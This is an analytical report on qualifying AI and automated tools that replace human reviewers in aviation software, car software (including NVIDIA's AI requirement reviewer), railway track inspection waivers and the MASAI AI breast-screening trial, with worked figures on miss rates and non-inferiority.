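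Suppose a language model reads software requirements and flags the faulty ones. The model needs no qualification if an engineer still reviews every requirement, because the engineer's review supplies the evidence. It does need qualification if the engineer reads only the flagged requirements, because nobody will read a dangerous requirement that the model misses. This arrangement can still look like human oversight, since a person reviews everything the model flags.

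DO-178C then sorts tools by three criteria:

- **Criterion 1** applies if the tool's output becomes part of the aircraft's software, so that the tool could insert an error. An example is a program that generates code from a design.
- **Criterion 2** applies if the tool automates a check and could miss an error, and the developer also uses its output to justify dropping or reducing some other step. An example is a tool that proves properties of the code, when the developer then leaves out certain tests.
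- **Criterion 3** applies if the tool could miss an error and the developer claims credit only for the check that it performs. An example is a program that compares code with a coding standard.

The criterion and the software level, which reflects the worst effect a fault could have, together determine the tool qualification level (TQL). TQL-1 is the most demanding.

| Worst effect of a software fault | Software level | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 |
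|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | A | TQL-1 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| Hazardous | B | TQL-2 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| Major | C | TQL-3 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Minor | D | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

### Missing an error and inserting one

The table sets much less strict requirements for tools that can only miss errors than for tools that can introduce them. The FAA order explains that such a tool lets an error into an aircraft only if somebody first makes the error and the tool then overlooks it. If engineers write 1,000 requirements, ten of them dangerous, and a checking tool misses 10% of the dangerous ones, one gets through. If a tool wrote the requirements equally badly and nobody checked them, all ten would get through.

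Qualifying a tool at TQL-5 takes much less work than qualifying a code generator for level A software. For a TQL-5 tool, the developer writes down what the tool has to do, installs it and tests it against that description, and doesn't need records of how its maker built it. The code generator has to satisfy much the same objectives as the aircraft's software itself.

A language model that took over one engineer's review would probably fall under criterion 3. It would then need only TQL-5, even for software whose failure could destroy an aircraft, and the developer would not have to know anything about how the model was trained. This leniency is reasonable only because aviation software also goes through other checks, above all extensive testing. Ordinary code changes approved by an AI may go through much less additional checking, and without it the AI's owner can't justify the same leniency.

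Criterion 2 applies when developers start removing those checks, which *DO-330/ED-215* (Pothon, 2013) describes as filters. Suppose 1,000 errors reach a code-analysis tool that misses 5% of them, and later tests miss 20% of the rest. Ten errors survive both filters. If the developer drops the tests because it trusts the tool, 50 survive, and the tool's miss rate would have to fall to 1% to bring the number back to ten. For software at levels A and B, the developer must therefore qualify the tool at TQL-4, which requires a description of everything the tool does, more detail about its internal structure, and evidence that it behaves as described.

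A tool's classification depends on its possible effect on the product, whatever the tool is called. The FAA order gives the example of a testing tool that adds measuring code to a program and removes it afterwards. Removing the code could damage the program, so the tool doesn't count as just a checking tool. An AI reviewer that rewrites faulty requirements would likewise come under criterion 1 if nobody reviewed the new text.

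Pothon argues that a developer also cannot avoid qualification by running two unqualified tools, because unqualified tools earn no credit, however many are used. This is one specialist's view, and an industry group that discussed the subject could not agree on it. Authorities have sometimes accepted a pair of unqualified tools for simple jobs such as comparing two files. Pothon would give some credit for a pair of qualified tools, but only if the developer shows that they are unlikely to share errors, and even a shared code library could rule that out.

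### The car industry's version

ISO 26262, the main safety standard for electronics and software in cars, requires two judgements about a tool. *Tool impact* is TI1 if a malfunction could not introduce or mask an error in anything safety-related, and TI2 otherwise. *Tool error detection* is the confidence that the tool's errors will be prevented or caught, rated high (TD1), medium (TD2) or lower (TD3).

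Together these ratings give a tool confidence level (TCL). A tool rated TI1 is always at TCL1. A tool rated TI2 is at TCL1, TCL2 or TCL3 if its detection rating is TD1, TD2 or TD3 respectively. TCL1 requires no qualification, so the numbering runs opposite to aviation's, where TQL-1 requires the most. Validas' *What Is the Tool Confidence Level?* explains that TCL1 means either that the tool has no impact on safety or that the user's existing processes are very likely to catch its errors.

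At TCL2 and TCL3, the developer must qualify the tool by one or more of four methods: a record of successful use, an assessment of how its maker developed it, tests of the tool, and development under a safety standard. The recommended methods depend on the confidence level and on how dangerous a failure of the car's software would be. For the most safety-critical software, the standard favours the last two.

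### NVIDIA's requirement reviewers

NVIDIA has applied these rules to an AI tool that reviews the software requirements for DriveOS, its operating system for cars. Di Miscio and Saracino (2026) presented the tool in *Applying AI to safety-critical product development*, a talk at a June workshop in London run by ELISA, a project on the use of Linux in safety-critical systems. Their slides are the company's own account and include no miss rate, false-alarm rate or comparison with human reviewers.

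It was built because manual review takes so much work. A car software project produces thousands of requirements, designs, tests and other items that have to agree with one another. Five thousand items make about 12.5 million pairs, and Di Miscio and Saracino estimate that reviewing them manually would take tens of thousands of engineering days. If so, engineers cannot have been comparing most of the pairs. For those pairs, the AI would be replacing almost no human checking, so even a mediocre AI reviewer could improve safety. That would not show that it can replace an engineer who reads each requirement.

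The tool breaks the requirements into small units and checks them for decomposition, correctness, completeness and consistency. A consistency check might catch one requirement that gives a sensor 50 milliseconds to respond and another that assumes it responds within 20 milliseconds. The AI grades the requirements but can't edit them, and an engineer decides how to handle each finding. Di Miscio and Saracino want AI to be used for reviewing requirements before it is used for writing them, for much the same reason that aviation treats the two uses differently.

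Their slides use the phrase "Deterministic AI Reviewers", but "deterministic" there refers to the input and the process, and the slides describe the AI's output as non-deterministic. Five of the tool's eight processing phases are deterministic, including those that validate a request, fetch the requirements and store the results. Two are mixed. In the remaining phase, language models analyse the requirements and produce the verdicts. The deterministic phases are valuable in an investigation because they let engineers establish which version of a requirement the model processed and what verdict it produced, but they are not evidence that the verdict was right.

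NVIDIA rates the tool TI2, because it could mask an error, and TD1, because the company has high confidence that other measures will prevent or catch the tool's errors. The expected result is TCL1, which requires no formal qualification. The supporting analysis covers the risks of malformed input, malformed output such as a flipped flag, false alarms, and misses. Ordinary software checks can handle the first two. The company relies on the tool's design, rules for how engineers use it, and later stages of development to guard against misses.

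The TD1 rating is easy to accept for a requirement that an engineer also reviews, but harder for the millions of pairs that nobody has time to compare. If the AI misses an error in one of those pairs, someone would have to find it in later work. Testing may not reveal it, because engineers write many tests from the requirements, and a test based on a wrong requirement will tend to confirm that requirement. NVIDIA acknowledges in its analysis that a missed error may be discovered late and affect safety.

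NVIDIA tunes the reviewer to miss few defects and accepts more false alarms as a result. Di Miscio and Saracino call an annoying alert better than "an invisible defect", and argue that an unnecessary second look takes little effort. Whether that holds depends on the number of alerts. Suppose 200 of 20,000 requirements are dangerous, and the tool catches 190 of them but also flags 10% of the harmless ones. Engineers then get 1,980 false alarms, more than ten for each real one, and may start dismissing alerts without much thought. In *Culture Clashes*, Thomas and Wagner (2026) warn of both over-reliance on language models in safety engineering and unwarranted rejection of them. Too many alarms make unwarranted rejection more likely.

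The slides propose measuring the tool's quality by comparing its output with reference answers. They list a measure of shared words, a measure of similar meaning, and a "judge", which is often another language model. They also warn that traditional measures score safety-critical nuances wrongly. "The system shall disable the motor" and "the system shall not disable the motor" differ by one word but have opposite meanings. All these measures test agreement with the reference answers, so they don't penalize the tool for missing errors that the people who wrote those answers also missed.

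NVIDIA does not claim to have replaced its human reviewers. Under its classification, nobody may use the tool as the sole evidence that requirements are adequate, and that claim still rests on human review. If NVIDIA later removed that review, the TD1 rating would lose much of its basis, the tool would probably fall to TCL2 or TCL3, and the company would have to qualify it. A TCL1 rating obtained with human review in place is therefore not evidence that the tool can replace that review.

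Other speakers at the workshop were also cautious. Charrier's *AI-Based Tooling* (2026), a presentation for the software company Wind River, concluded that a human must stay in the loop until the qualification standards are updated. In 2026, EASA, the European Union's aviation regulator, took the position that an AI tool would need no qualification if people or other tools fully and independently verified its output, and would otherwise need qualification in proportion to the risk. ELISA's *AI-based Tooling* (2026) lists a draft of ISO 22440 with an appendix on qualifying AI tools, and an aviation standard, ED-324, planned for the end of 2026.

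### Repeatable output and correct output

Charrier objects that AI results are approximate and non-deterministic, which doesn't suit the qualification process. The Forum for Aeronautical Software, a user group for the aviation standards, states in *FTP1015 DO-330/ED-215 Annex A Table T-10 TQL 5* (2020) that even the plan for a tool at TQL-5, the least strict level, has to cover how the developer will ensure determinism.

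Many people take "deterministic" to mean that the same input always gives the same output. A developer can come close to this with a language model by freezing its version and switching off the random choice of words. This makes faults easier to reproduce and investigate, but it doesn't make the verdicts more likely to be correct. If the model overlooks a missing time limit once, it will overlook it every time, so repeating the run provides no further evidence that the verdict is right. At the same workshop, according to ELISA, a speaker told the audience to disregard a cost comparison in the slides because an AI search tool had made it up, and the figure would have been just as wrong if the tool had repeated it on every run.

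Repeatability can even make a reviewer less safe. Suppose a model's answers vary, so that it misses any given error in 10% of runs. If engineers run it three times and act on any alarm, the miss rate falls to 0.1%, assuming the runs are independent. Real runs of one model are far from independent, so the gain would be smaller. A perfectly repeatable model that misses 10% of errors gains nothing from extra runs, because it misses the same errors every time.

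A repeatable result also holds only for exactly the same wording, and engineers reword requirements throughout a project.

The FAA order rejected the strict reading for most tools. It treated a tool as deterministic if the developer could establish that its output was correct. The output could vary as long as every possible variation was correct. Its example was a diagram-based tool whose output depended partly on the order of entries in hidden tables, which the user could not control. Under this reading, a language model may word its warnings differently each time, but the developer must still show that its verdicts are correct, which requires an independent way to check them.

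### The requirement that nobody can finish writing

For a conventional checking tool, the developer defines correct behavior in the tool operational requirements, a document that describes what the tool must do and where. For example, a code checker might have to flag every loop with no upper limit. Testers can check this by running the tool on loops with and without limits.

Whether a tool "notices unsafe requirements" is much harder to test. For example, the requirement "when the driver presses the accelerator, the parking brake shall release" is clear, easy to test and may agree with every other requirement, but it is dangerous if the driver brushes the pedal while leaning across to help a child out of the car. A reviewer finds the problem by thinking about what people do in cars, and nobody can list all of those actions in advance.

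DO-330 makes some allowance for incomplete requirements. Pothon explains that users must also *validate* a tool. They review whether its written requirements are complete and relevant, and run it in its working environment to see whether it meets their needs, including unwritten ones. For an AI reviewer, most of the evidence would have to come from this validation, and a seeded test would be a natural way to do it. But DO-330 sets no maximum miss rate, so the developer and the authority would have to agree on a margin and a sample size. They would also need a change impact analysis whenever the tool changed, which for an AI reviewer includes every model update.

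### Splitting the review into narrow questions

Supporters of AI review can reply that much of a reviewer's job consists of questions with clear answers, such as whether a requirement states a time limit, whether it covers a failed sensor, or whether any two requirements use different units for the same signal. Engineers would nearly always agree on the answers, so a developer can put each question into the tool's requirements and test the tool's answers on examples.

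Current practice supports this approach. When a tool checks code against a coding standard, Pothon would give the tool credit only for the rules it verifies, and people or other tools have to cover the rest. The FAA order also suggested that developers analyse what a checking tool will not do and fill the gap, for example by extending people's checklists. As in the two-pump example, a conventional program could take the simplest questions, such as the one about units, and leave those that depend on understanding a sentence to the language model.

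The testing is also feasible for a large company, though it is a lot of work. Suppose the checklist has 40 questions and testers seed 300 defects for each, or 12,000 in total. If the model misses none, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1% on its miss rate for each question.

An AI that checks requirements only against the 40 rules will miss dangers that break none of them. Suppose that 80 of 100 dangerous requirements break a rule, the other 20 are dangerous for some other reason, and human reviewers miss ten of the 100. An AI that misses 1% of rule violations will miss about one of the 80 and all of the other 20. That is about 21 in total, roughly twice as many as the humans miss, even though the AI passed every test. If only one of the 100 broke no rule, the AI would miss about two, far fewer than the humans.

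A company could estimate this split from its own records by counting how many of the dangerous requirements that reviewers caught would have failed a question on the list. It should count only those caught after it finished the list, since a checklist written from old errors will cover those errors well. Even then, the count would leave out any danger the reviewers missed.

Some dangers are hard to turn into narrow questions. If a requirement is missing, there is no sentence to examine. The tool could check that every hazard in the project's hazard analysis has a matching requirement, but this helps only if the analysis is complete. Two sensible requirements can also be dangerous together. For example, a car may have to lock its doors whenever it is moving and unlock them after a crash. A reviewer might notice that these requirements conflict if the car is still rolling after the crash, and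 a question about this can then go on the checklist. A developer who gives the narrow questions to an AI therefore still needs engineers to read the requirements without a checklist, or new questions will come mostly from failed tests and accidents.

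## Railways: automated track inspection in place of visual inspection

European railway law lets a railway company justify a new system by showing that it closely resembles one already known to be safe. This seems like a natural way to argue for replacing a human reviewer. It gives the existing arrangement a larger role than in aviation, where qualifying a tool doesn't require anyone to measure how well people did the same job.

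The method comes from the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013). A company that wants to change something on a railway first decides whether the change affects safety. If it does, the company's experts judge whether it is *significant*. They consider the worst credible result of a failure, how new and complex the change is, and whether the company could monitor and reverse it. They must also consider recent changes that each seemed insignificant alone. Otherwise a railway could cut inspections by a tenth every year and have each cut judged insignificant.

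If the change is not significant, the company only has to record its reasons. If it is significant, the company identifies the hazards, shows that the risk from each is acceptable, and brings in an independent body to assess its work.

### Three ways to accept a risk

For each hazard, the company can use one or more of three methods:

- **Codes of practice.** The company follows a widely recognised standard that controls the hazard, such as limits on the distance between the rails.
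- **Comparison with a reference system.** The company points to a similar system, already in use, that controls the hazard well enough.
- **Explicit risk estimation.** Analysts estimate how often the hazard would cause harm and how severe the harm would be, then compare the result with an acceptable level. Under a 2015 amendment, one failure per billion operating hours is rare enough for a technical function whose failure could lead directly to a catastrophic accident. That is the level that Littlewood and Strigini showed to be out of reach of testing.

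A reference system must meet four conditions. It must have proved acceptably safe in use, so that it would still be approved today. Its functions and its connections to other systems must be similar to those of the new system. It must also be used under similar operating conditions and in a similar environment. A track scanner that has worked safely for ten years on a warm, straight freight line is therefore a poor reference for the same scanner on a snowy mountain line with passenger trains. Where the two systems differ, the company must show in another way that the new one is at least as safe, or add safety measures.

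The company makes this comparison hazard by hazard. Suppose a laser scanner replaces an inspector who looks for rails that have spread apart and for broken ties, the beams that hold the rails in place. The scanner also looks for spread rails, so the inspector can serve as the reference for that hazard. But the scanner doesn't examine ties, so broken ties need a separate argument, however accurately the scanner measures the rails.

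### The American test programmes

American railroads and track workers have been arguing for years over whether railroads may cut visual inspections in return for using automated inspection. Federal rules require inspectors to examine most busy track by eye twice a week, on foot or from a slow vehicle. Machines on railcars and locomotives can measure the track's *geometry*, which includes the distance between the rails (the gauge), their alignment, and the height of one relative to the other. Railroads may already run these machines as often as they like.

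In 2018 the regulator, the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), began approving test programmes that combined geometry measurement with fewer visual inspections (FRA, 2025). BNSF, one of the largest freight railroads, tested the combination on 1,348 miles of track in Nebraska and Wyoming. A federal appeals court rejected a challenge to that programme (D.C. Circuit, 2019).

The programmes were a weak experiment because each tested a slightly different inspection frequency, and several railroads never went below the frequency that the rules already required. Those railroads could test the effect of adding machines, but not of taking inspections away. The railroads pointed to falling numbers of geometry defects, which is a real benefit but gives no information about broken ties. FRA concluded only that the machines had shown "potential safety benefits". An advisory group met 11 times to review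 the results, and its task closed in March 2024 without a consensus.

Meanwhile, BNSF had asked to use the arrangement across its whole network. In January 2021 FRA allowed it on another 4,635 miles, between Chicago and Los Angeles, but refused the rest because weather, geography and operations varied too much. A European assessor could reject a reference system for much the same reasons. BNSF next asked for 4,717 more miles, including its route from Chicago to Seattle. FRA refused in 2022 and again in 2023, when it objected that the machines cannot directly detect problems with drainage, vegetation, ties, joint bars, switches and crossings.

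A second appeals court overruled the agency. In *BNSF Railway Company versus Federal Railroad Administration*, Judge Smith (2024) held that FRA applied the wrong test by requiring BNSF to show that safety would improve. The law requires only that a waiver be in the public interest and "consistent with railroad safety". That standard is closer to a non-inferiority test, although the law sets no margin. The court also found that FRA had ignored its own earlier reasoning, and that it had promised to expand the waiver if BNSF met certain conditions. The court described the earlier waiver as apparently "an unqualified success" and ordered FRA to expand it.

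The ruling is weak evidence that the substitution is safe, because the judges reviewed the agency's reasoning and had no estimate of missed defects. Judge Graves agreed that FRA had failed to justify its refusal, but dissented from the order to expand. He thought FRA had promised nothing and could reasonably have worried about safety problems that take years to appear.

### What FRA granted in 2025

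The Association of American Railroads (AAR), the industry's trade body, asked for a much larger change in April 2025. Its members would inspect track by eye twice a month instead of twice a week and measure track geometry monthly. They would have 72 hours to deal with a geometry defect, or 48 hours if it was serious.

In December 2025 FRA granted part of the request for five years, on these main conditions:

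- Inspectors examine the track at least once a week, and machines measure main track and sidings at least once a month.
- A qualified person reviews the machine's data, and the railroad verifies each defect on site. It must protect trains from serious defects as soon as the reviewer has validated the data, and from others within 24 hours. A serious defect is one that lowers the track's permitted speed by two or more classes.
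- If the machines find more than 2 defects per 100 miles tested, or more than 0.1 serious ones, the railroad returns to the normal schedule of visual inspections until the numbers recover.
- Railroads send FRA monthly reports on inspections, defects and derailments, which FRA publishes.

The deadline for acting on a defect starts only when the reviewer validates the data. FRA tells railroads to validate it promptly but sets no specific time limit. An inspector who finds the same defect can act immediately, so the railroad may lose some of the inspector's power to stop trains even where the machine is better at finding defects.

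The limits on defects also cover only track geometry, while cutting visual inspections mainly threatens the detection of other defects. Broken ties could become more common without affecting either limit until the rails began to move. The limits are also not very sensitive. According to BMWED's *CSX-T Moves Forward with ATI Waiver Implementation* (2026), a summary by the track workers' union, the railroad CSX found 60 geometry defects in 26,730 miles of machine testing in April 2026, before it began using the waiver. That rate, 0.22 per 100 miles, could rise about ninefold before CSX had to restore the visual inspections. CSX also reports its 40 stretches of line as a single group, so a bad stretch can go unnoticed in the average.

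FRA can pause the waiver after bad track causes derailments, but that would not prevent those derailments. The agency did correct one fault of the test programmes by telling railroads that they cannot use their data to show that reducing visual inspections is safe unless they actually reduce them.

### What each side can show

Railroads mainly argue that machines inspect track more often, more precisely and more consistently than people do. *Statement for the Record* (Jefferies, 2026), AAR's testimony to a Senate subcommittee, describes locomotives that take laser measurements at every foot of track while hauling freight. BNSF now inspects track this way at least weekly. Union Pacific compares repeated measurements to predict months ahead where track will need maintenance. Supporters add that inspectors could spend more time on high-risk places and less time exposed to injury.

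In *Transportation Labor Opposes Rail Industry's Dangerous Push to Weaken Track Inspections* (2025), TTD, a federation of transport unions, supports automated track inspection because it detects certain geometry defects better than the human eye, but objects to losing the visual inspections that find other problems. The federation also argues that inspectors notice trouble before it becomes a defect, and that managers reading computer reports will take over judgements now made by someone looking at the track.

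CSX's figures for April fit both arguments. Its inspectors found 252 defects in 56,989 miles of visual inspection, and none of them concerned geometry. The machines found 60 geometry defects that month. Figures that BMWED took from BNSF's submission are similar. Inspectors found 7,142 defects, of which only 156 concerned geometry, while machines found 719 geometry defects. But inspectors found at least 42 serious geometry defects, and the machines found only 10. Inspectors may have found some of theirs between machine runs or on track that the machines didn't cover.

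Both sides also use much cruder numbers. BMWED's *AAR Told Congress to Follow the Data. We Did* (2026) reports that inspectors found about eight defects for every one found by machines in the first month of reduced inspections. Counts for that month on the union's website imply a ratio of nearly 13 to one. The union also says AAR has relied on claims that machines find 200 defects for every one found by eye. These ratios compare methods that look for different things at different frequencies, and none is a miss rate, because nobody knows how many defects both methods overlooked. A fairer test would send the inspector and the machine over the same track on the same day, then have a team examine it thoroughly enough to establish which defects were there.

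Inspectors could not confirm 33% of the defects that CSX's machines reported. Some were probably measurement errors, but others may have been real faults that appear only under the weight of a train, so an unconfirmed defect is not necessarily a false alarm.

BMWED's best-known figure is that machines can detect only 26% of all track defects. TTD makes a different claim, that they can detect 26% of the *types* of defect. The number may well come from a count of types. FRA's waiver lists six geometry measures, and a letter from senators, published by Sen. Gillibrand's office (2025), refers to 17 other kinds of problem that inspectors look for. Six out of 23 is 26%. If so, the figure doesn't show how common or dangerous each type is.

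The unions' best argument is that railroads can already run the machines, so they don't need to cut visual inspections to get the benefit. The court in the BNSF case agreed that the relevant comparison is between machines with full visual inspection and machines with less of it. AAR's claim that 2025 had the lowest rate of track-caused accidents on record does not support the cut, which had not yet begun industry-wide. To justify the cut, railroads need evidence that inspectors' time is better spent elsewhere or that doing fewer inspections prevents injuries. The waiver included an invitation to collect data on earlier detection, injuries and efficiency, which CSX declined.

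### A coverage table

A table of hazards against inspection methods makes the disagreement easier to see. The list of hazards should come from the inspector's job and past accidents, because a list taken from the machine's specification would contain only what the machine measures. The last column describes the machine-learning cameras that some railroads run alongside the geometry machines to recognise defects.

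| Type of defect | Inspector | Geometry machine | Learned camera system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gauge, alignment and level | Often misses small faults | Yes, on the track it covers | Not its main purpose |
| Broken rails and joint bars | If visible | Not directly | Yes, but how reliably needs testing |
| Broken ties and missing spikes | Yes | Only if the rails have moved | Needs testing |
| Damaged switches and crossings | Yes | Not directly | Needs testing |
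| Poor drainage and overgrown plants | Yes | Not directly | Needs testing |
| Washouts and objects on the track | Yes | Not reliably | Needs testing |

"Yes" means only that the method looks for the defect, and it may still miss some. The waiver does not require monthly measurement of crossover tracks or of the diverging routes at switches, so the machine's coverage has gaps even in the first row.

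If a railroad replaced all visual inspection with geometry machines, it would have no direct check for most of the defect types in the table. The waiver keeps a weekly visual inspection, so every type still has some coverage, but defects that the machines don't check for directly can stay in the track longer.

That delay can outweigh a large improvement in detecting geometry defects. Suppose 100 dangerous defects appear in a year, 10 of geometry and 90 of other kinds. On each visit, an inspector has a 10% chance of noticing a given geometry defect and a 50% chance of noticing any other. With two visits a week, geometry defects last about 33 days on average and other defects about 5. With one visit a week, the other defects last 10.5 days. A machine that runs monthly and detects every geometry defect finds each one after 15 days on average, ignoring any that an inspector notices first. Total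 exposure is the number of defects multiplied by the days they last.

| Arrangement | Geometry defects | Other defects | Total defect-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector twice a week | 330 | 470 | 800 |
| Monthly machine, inspector once a week | 150 | 950 | 1,100 |
| Monthly machine, inspector twice a week | 150 | 470 | 620 |

The second arrangement more than halves the exposure to geometry defects but raises total exposure by more than a third. The third is best, as the unions argue. The result depends on the mix of defects. If 40 of the 100 defects were geometry defects, the second arrangement would cut the total from about 1,650 defect-days to about 1,230. More frequent machine runs would also help the railroads' case. A real calculation would give more weight to the defects most likely to derail a train, but neither side has published the data needed to do this.

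### Where the dispute stood in late 2026

Union Pacific and BNSF cut visual inspections to once a week on parts of their networks in March and April 2026, and CSX planned to follow in July. BMWED estimated that the waiver would then cover nearly a third of the track miles of the largest American railroads.

According to BMWED, the first month's reports showed that BNSF had left more than 1,000 miles untested and that three of Union Pacific's routes had exceeded the limit on serious geometry defects. Union Pacific also reported three derailments on waiver track in just over a month. Without their causes or the usual rate on the same track, the derailments are not evidence that fewer inspections led to more accidents, though BMWED presents them as a warning sign.

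Four trains derailed near Altoona, Pennsylvania, in 2026, two of them after the waiver took effect there on August 2. The railroad, Norfolk Southern, told the Altoona Mirror that it had not reduced visual inspections in the region (*Norfolk Southern*, 2026). If so, reduced inspection cannot explain those two derailments.

FRA plans to consider further cuts after the waiver's first year, but Congress may move in the opposite direction. According to BMWED (2026), a House committee voted 35–31 in May 2026 for an amendment by Representative Dina Titus that would write twice-weekly visual inspection into law. The committee then voted 62–2 to send the whole transport bill to the House, but in August the Senate voted to extend the existing transport programmes.

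The amendment that Titus proposed would bar the government from waiving a track safety rule if the alternative method "fails to identify or detect all defect conditions" that the regulations recognise as unsafe. A railroad could then not stop detecting one type of defect in exchange for detecting another better. But human inspectors would fail the same test, since CSX's inspectors found no geometry defects in a month when its machines found 60. A fairer rule would require the new arrangement as a whole to cover every hazard that the old one covered, and to find each about as quickly.

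### Why learned inspection is harder to assess

The geometry machines in this dispute are largely conventional measuring equipment. Their design documents list what they measure, and engineers can check them against track they have measured by hand. The list doesn't include drainage or missing spikes. Both sides know roughly where the gaps are but disagree about how much they matter.

For the camera systems, engineers have to fill in the last column of the table by testing. BNSF's system uses machine learning to find defects such as broken rails and joint bars. Jefferies reports that it found 1,900 defects on 160,000 miles of track in 2025, most of them long before a manual inspection would have, but gives no figure for the defects it missed. A design document can show that engineers meant the system to find broken joint bars, but not whether it recognises one that is half covered by snow,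 or one of an old design that rarely appears in the training pictures. A single "yes" in the table can hide many such gaps, as it can when an AI takes over permission checks on a coding agent's commands.

A retrained version of an inspection system might find more broken joint bars overall but miss a type that the old version caught. Under the European method, the old version could then no longer serve as the reference for that hazard, even though both versions have the same cameras, purpose and name.

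## Breast screening: a randomised trial of AI in place of a second reader

Breast screening has better records of what reviewers miss than track inspection, where neither side in the dispute knows how many defects the inspectors and the machines both overlooked. A cancer that radiologists miss often grows until the woman or her doctor notices it, and researchers can then use a cancer registry to link it to her last mammogram. A team in southern Sweden used these records to test whether AI could take over most of the second radiologist's work.

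European guidelines recommend *double reading*, in which two radiologists examine every mammogram. The radiologists' safety function is to ensure that no woman whose mammogram shows a cancer gets an all-clear. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, cites a pooled analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. The Swedish programme finds about five per 1,000, so the second reader may account for roughly one in eleven of the cancers found. Double reading requires twice as many readings, and many countries are short of breast radiologists.

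### Which human reading the trial removed

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) enrolled women at four Swedish screening sites between April 2021 and December 2022. Its final analysis, published in January 2026, covered 105,915 women. After each woman's mammogram, a computer randomly assigned her to one of two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read the images, and the second could see the first one's assessment. In the AI group, a program called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. Examinations scoring 1 to 9 went to one radiologist, and those scoring 10 went to two. For scores of 8 and above, Transpara also marked suspicious areas, which the radiologists looked at only after reading the unmarked images.

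In Lång and colleagues' safety analysis of the first 80,000 women, 36,815 of the 39,996 women in the AI group (92%) scored 1 to 9 and so had one human reader instead of two. Another 2,875 scored 10 and had two readers. Transpara failed to score the remaining 306, who got ordinary double reading. Radiologists still read every image and made every decision to recall a woman for more tests.

The 7% of examinations that scored 10 contained 208 of the 244 cancers that screening found in the AI group. Most of the women with these cancers therefore still had two human readers, who also had the AI's marks. MASAI mainly tested whether AI can decide which examinations need a second reader, and it provides less evidence on whether AI can do the second reader's job.

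Lång and colleagues deliberately showed radiologists the risk scores to "take advantage of the bias" this would introduce. They expected high scores to make radiologists more alert and low scores to reduce false alarms. A comparison of Transpara with a radiologist on stored images would miss these effects. MASAI included them because it randomised women between two complete workflows, but its results don't show how much the triage, the scores and the marks each contributed. MASAI also did not test a workflow that uses the triage but hides the scores.

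### Why the trial counted interval cancers

The trial's main outcome was the rate of *interval cancers* in each group. These are breast cancers that screening did not find and that doctors diagnose before the next screening round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled round. They are often aggressive.

Agreement with radiologists would have been a much poorer measure. Because cancer is rare, a program that cleared everybody would have agreed with the control group's radiologists 98% of the time. Those radiologists also cleared 93 women who later turned out to have interval cancers. A program that copied all their decisions would have scored perfectly despite clearing the same 93 women, while one that caught some of those cancers would have scored lower.

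Radiology has adopted software on weaker evidence before. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Pesapane, a breast radiologist in Milan, recounts how American clinics widely adopted computer-aided detection, an earlier kind of software that marked suspicious areas. Years later, studies of hundreds of thousands of women failed to show the benefit that everyone had assumed.

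Interval cancers are an imperfect measure of readers' errors because some were not visible at screening. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined the screening mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers and, even in hindsight, found nothing abnormal in 82 cases (69%). The interval cancer total includes such cases, although no reader could fairly be blamed for them.

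### Non-inferiority and the 12% headline

The main results come from Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The figures for readings, recalls and cancers found at screening come from Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*. The number of interval cancers in each group comes from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

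| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists did 44% less reading in the AI group. Screening missed 19.5% of known cancers with AI (sensitivity 80.5%) and 26.2% without it (sensitivity 73.8%). The false-alarm rate was 1.5% in both groups (specificity 98.5%).

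Before the trial, the team set a margin of 20%, so the AI group could have at most 20% more interval cancers than the control group. They chose it by weighing interval cancers against the reading work saved. At the control group's rate, this margin would allow about 35 extra interval cancers per 100,000 women. The observed ratio of the AI group's rate to the control group's was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end is below 1.20, so AI-supported reading was non-inferior. By a standard approximation, just two more interval cancers in the AI group would have raised the upper end to about 1.21, above the 1.20 limit.

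The trial doesn't establish the headline claim that AI reduced interval cancers by 12%. That figure comes from the same ratio of 0.88, and the confidence interval runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. If the two workflows were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 41% of the time. Gommers and colleagues acknowledge that the study "was not powered to show superiority" (quoted in Hall, 2026, *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*). A trial would need well over half a million women in each group to have an 80% chance of confirming a true reduction of 12%. The AI group also had fewer interval cancers larger than two centimetres (38 against 48) and fewer of the more aggressive types (43 against 59), but Gommers and colleagues present these counts only as description.

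The 20% margin also allows a larger rise in preventable misses than it appears to. If the Swiss proportions held in Sweden, only about 29 of the control group's 93 interval cancers were visible at screening. The margin allowed about 19 more interval cancers. If all of those had been visible, the misses that a careful reader could have prevented would have risen by nearly two-thirds, and the AI would still have been within the margin. The AI group had fewer interval cancers than the control group, so this is no sign of harm in MASAI. But another screening programme that copies the margin should know that it permits an increase of this size.

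### What the higher sensitivity means

The improvement in sensitivity is statistically significant, but it comes mostly from the 76 extra cancers found at screening in the AI group rather than from its 11 fewer interval cancers. Even with 93 interval cancers, the same number as the control group, the AI group would still have had a higher sensitivity, at about 78%.

By the end of follow-up, doctors had diagnosed 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the control group, although randomisation should have given the groups about the same number. Chance may explain part of the difference, but the rest is probably due to undiagnosed cancers in the control group. Some of these will presumably be found at a later screening, in which case the AI gave women in its group an earlier diagnosis. Others might never cause harm, and finding such cancers (overdiagnosis) leads to needless treatment.

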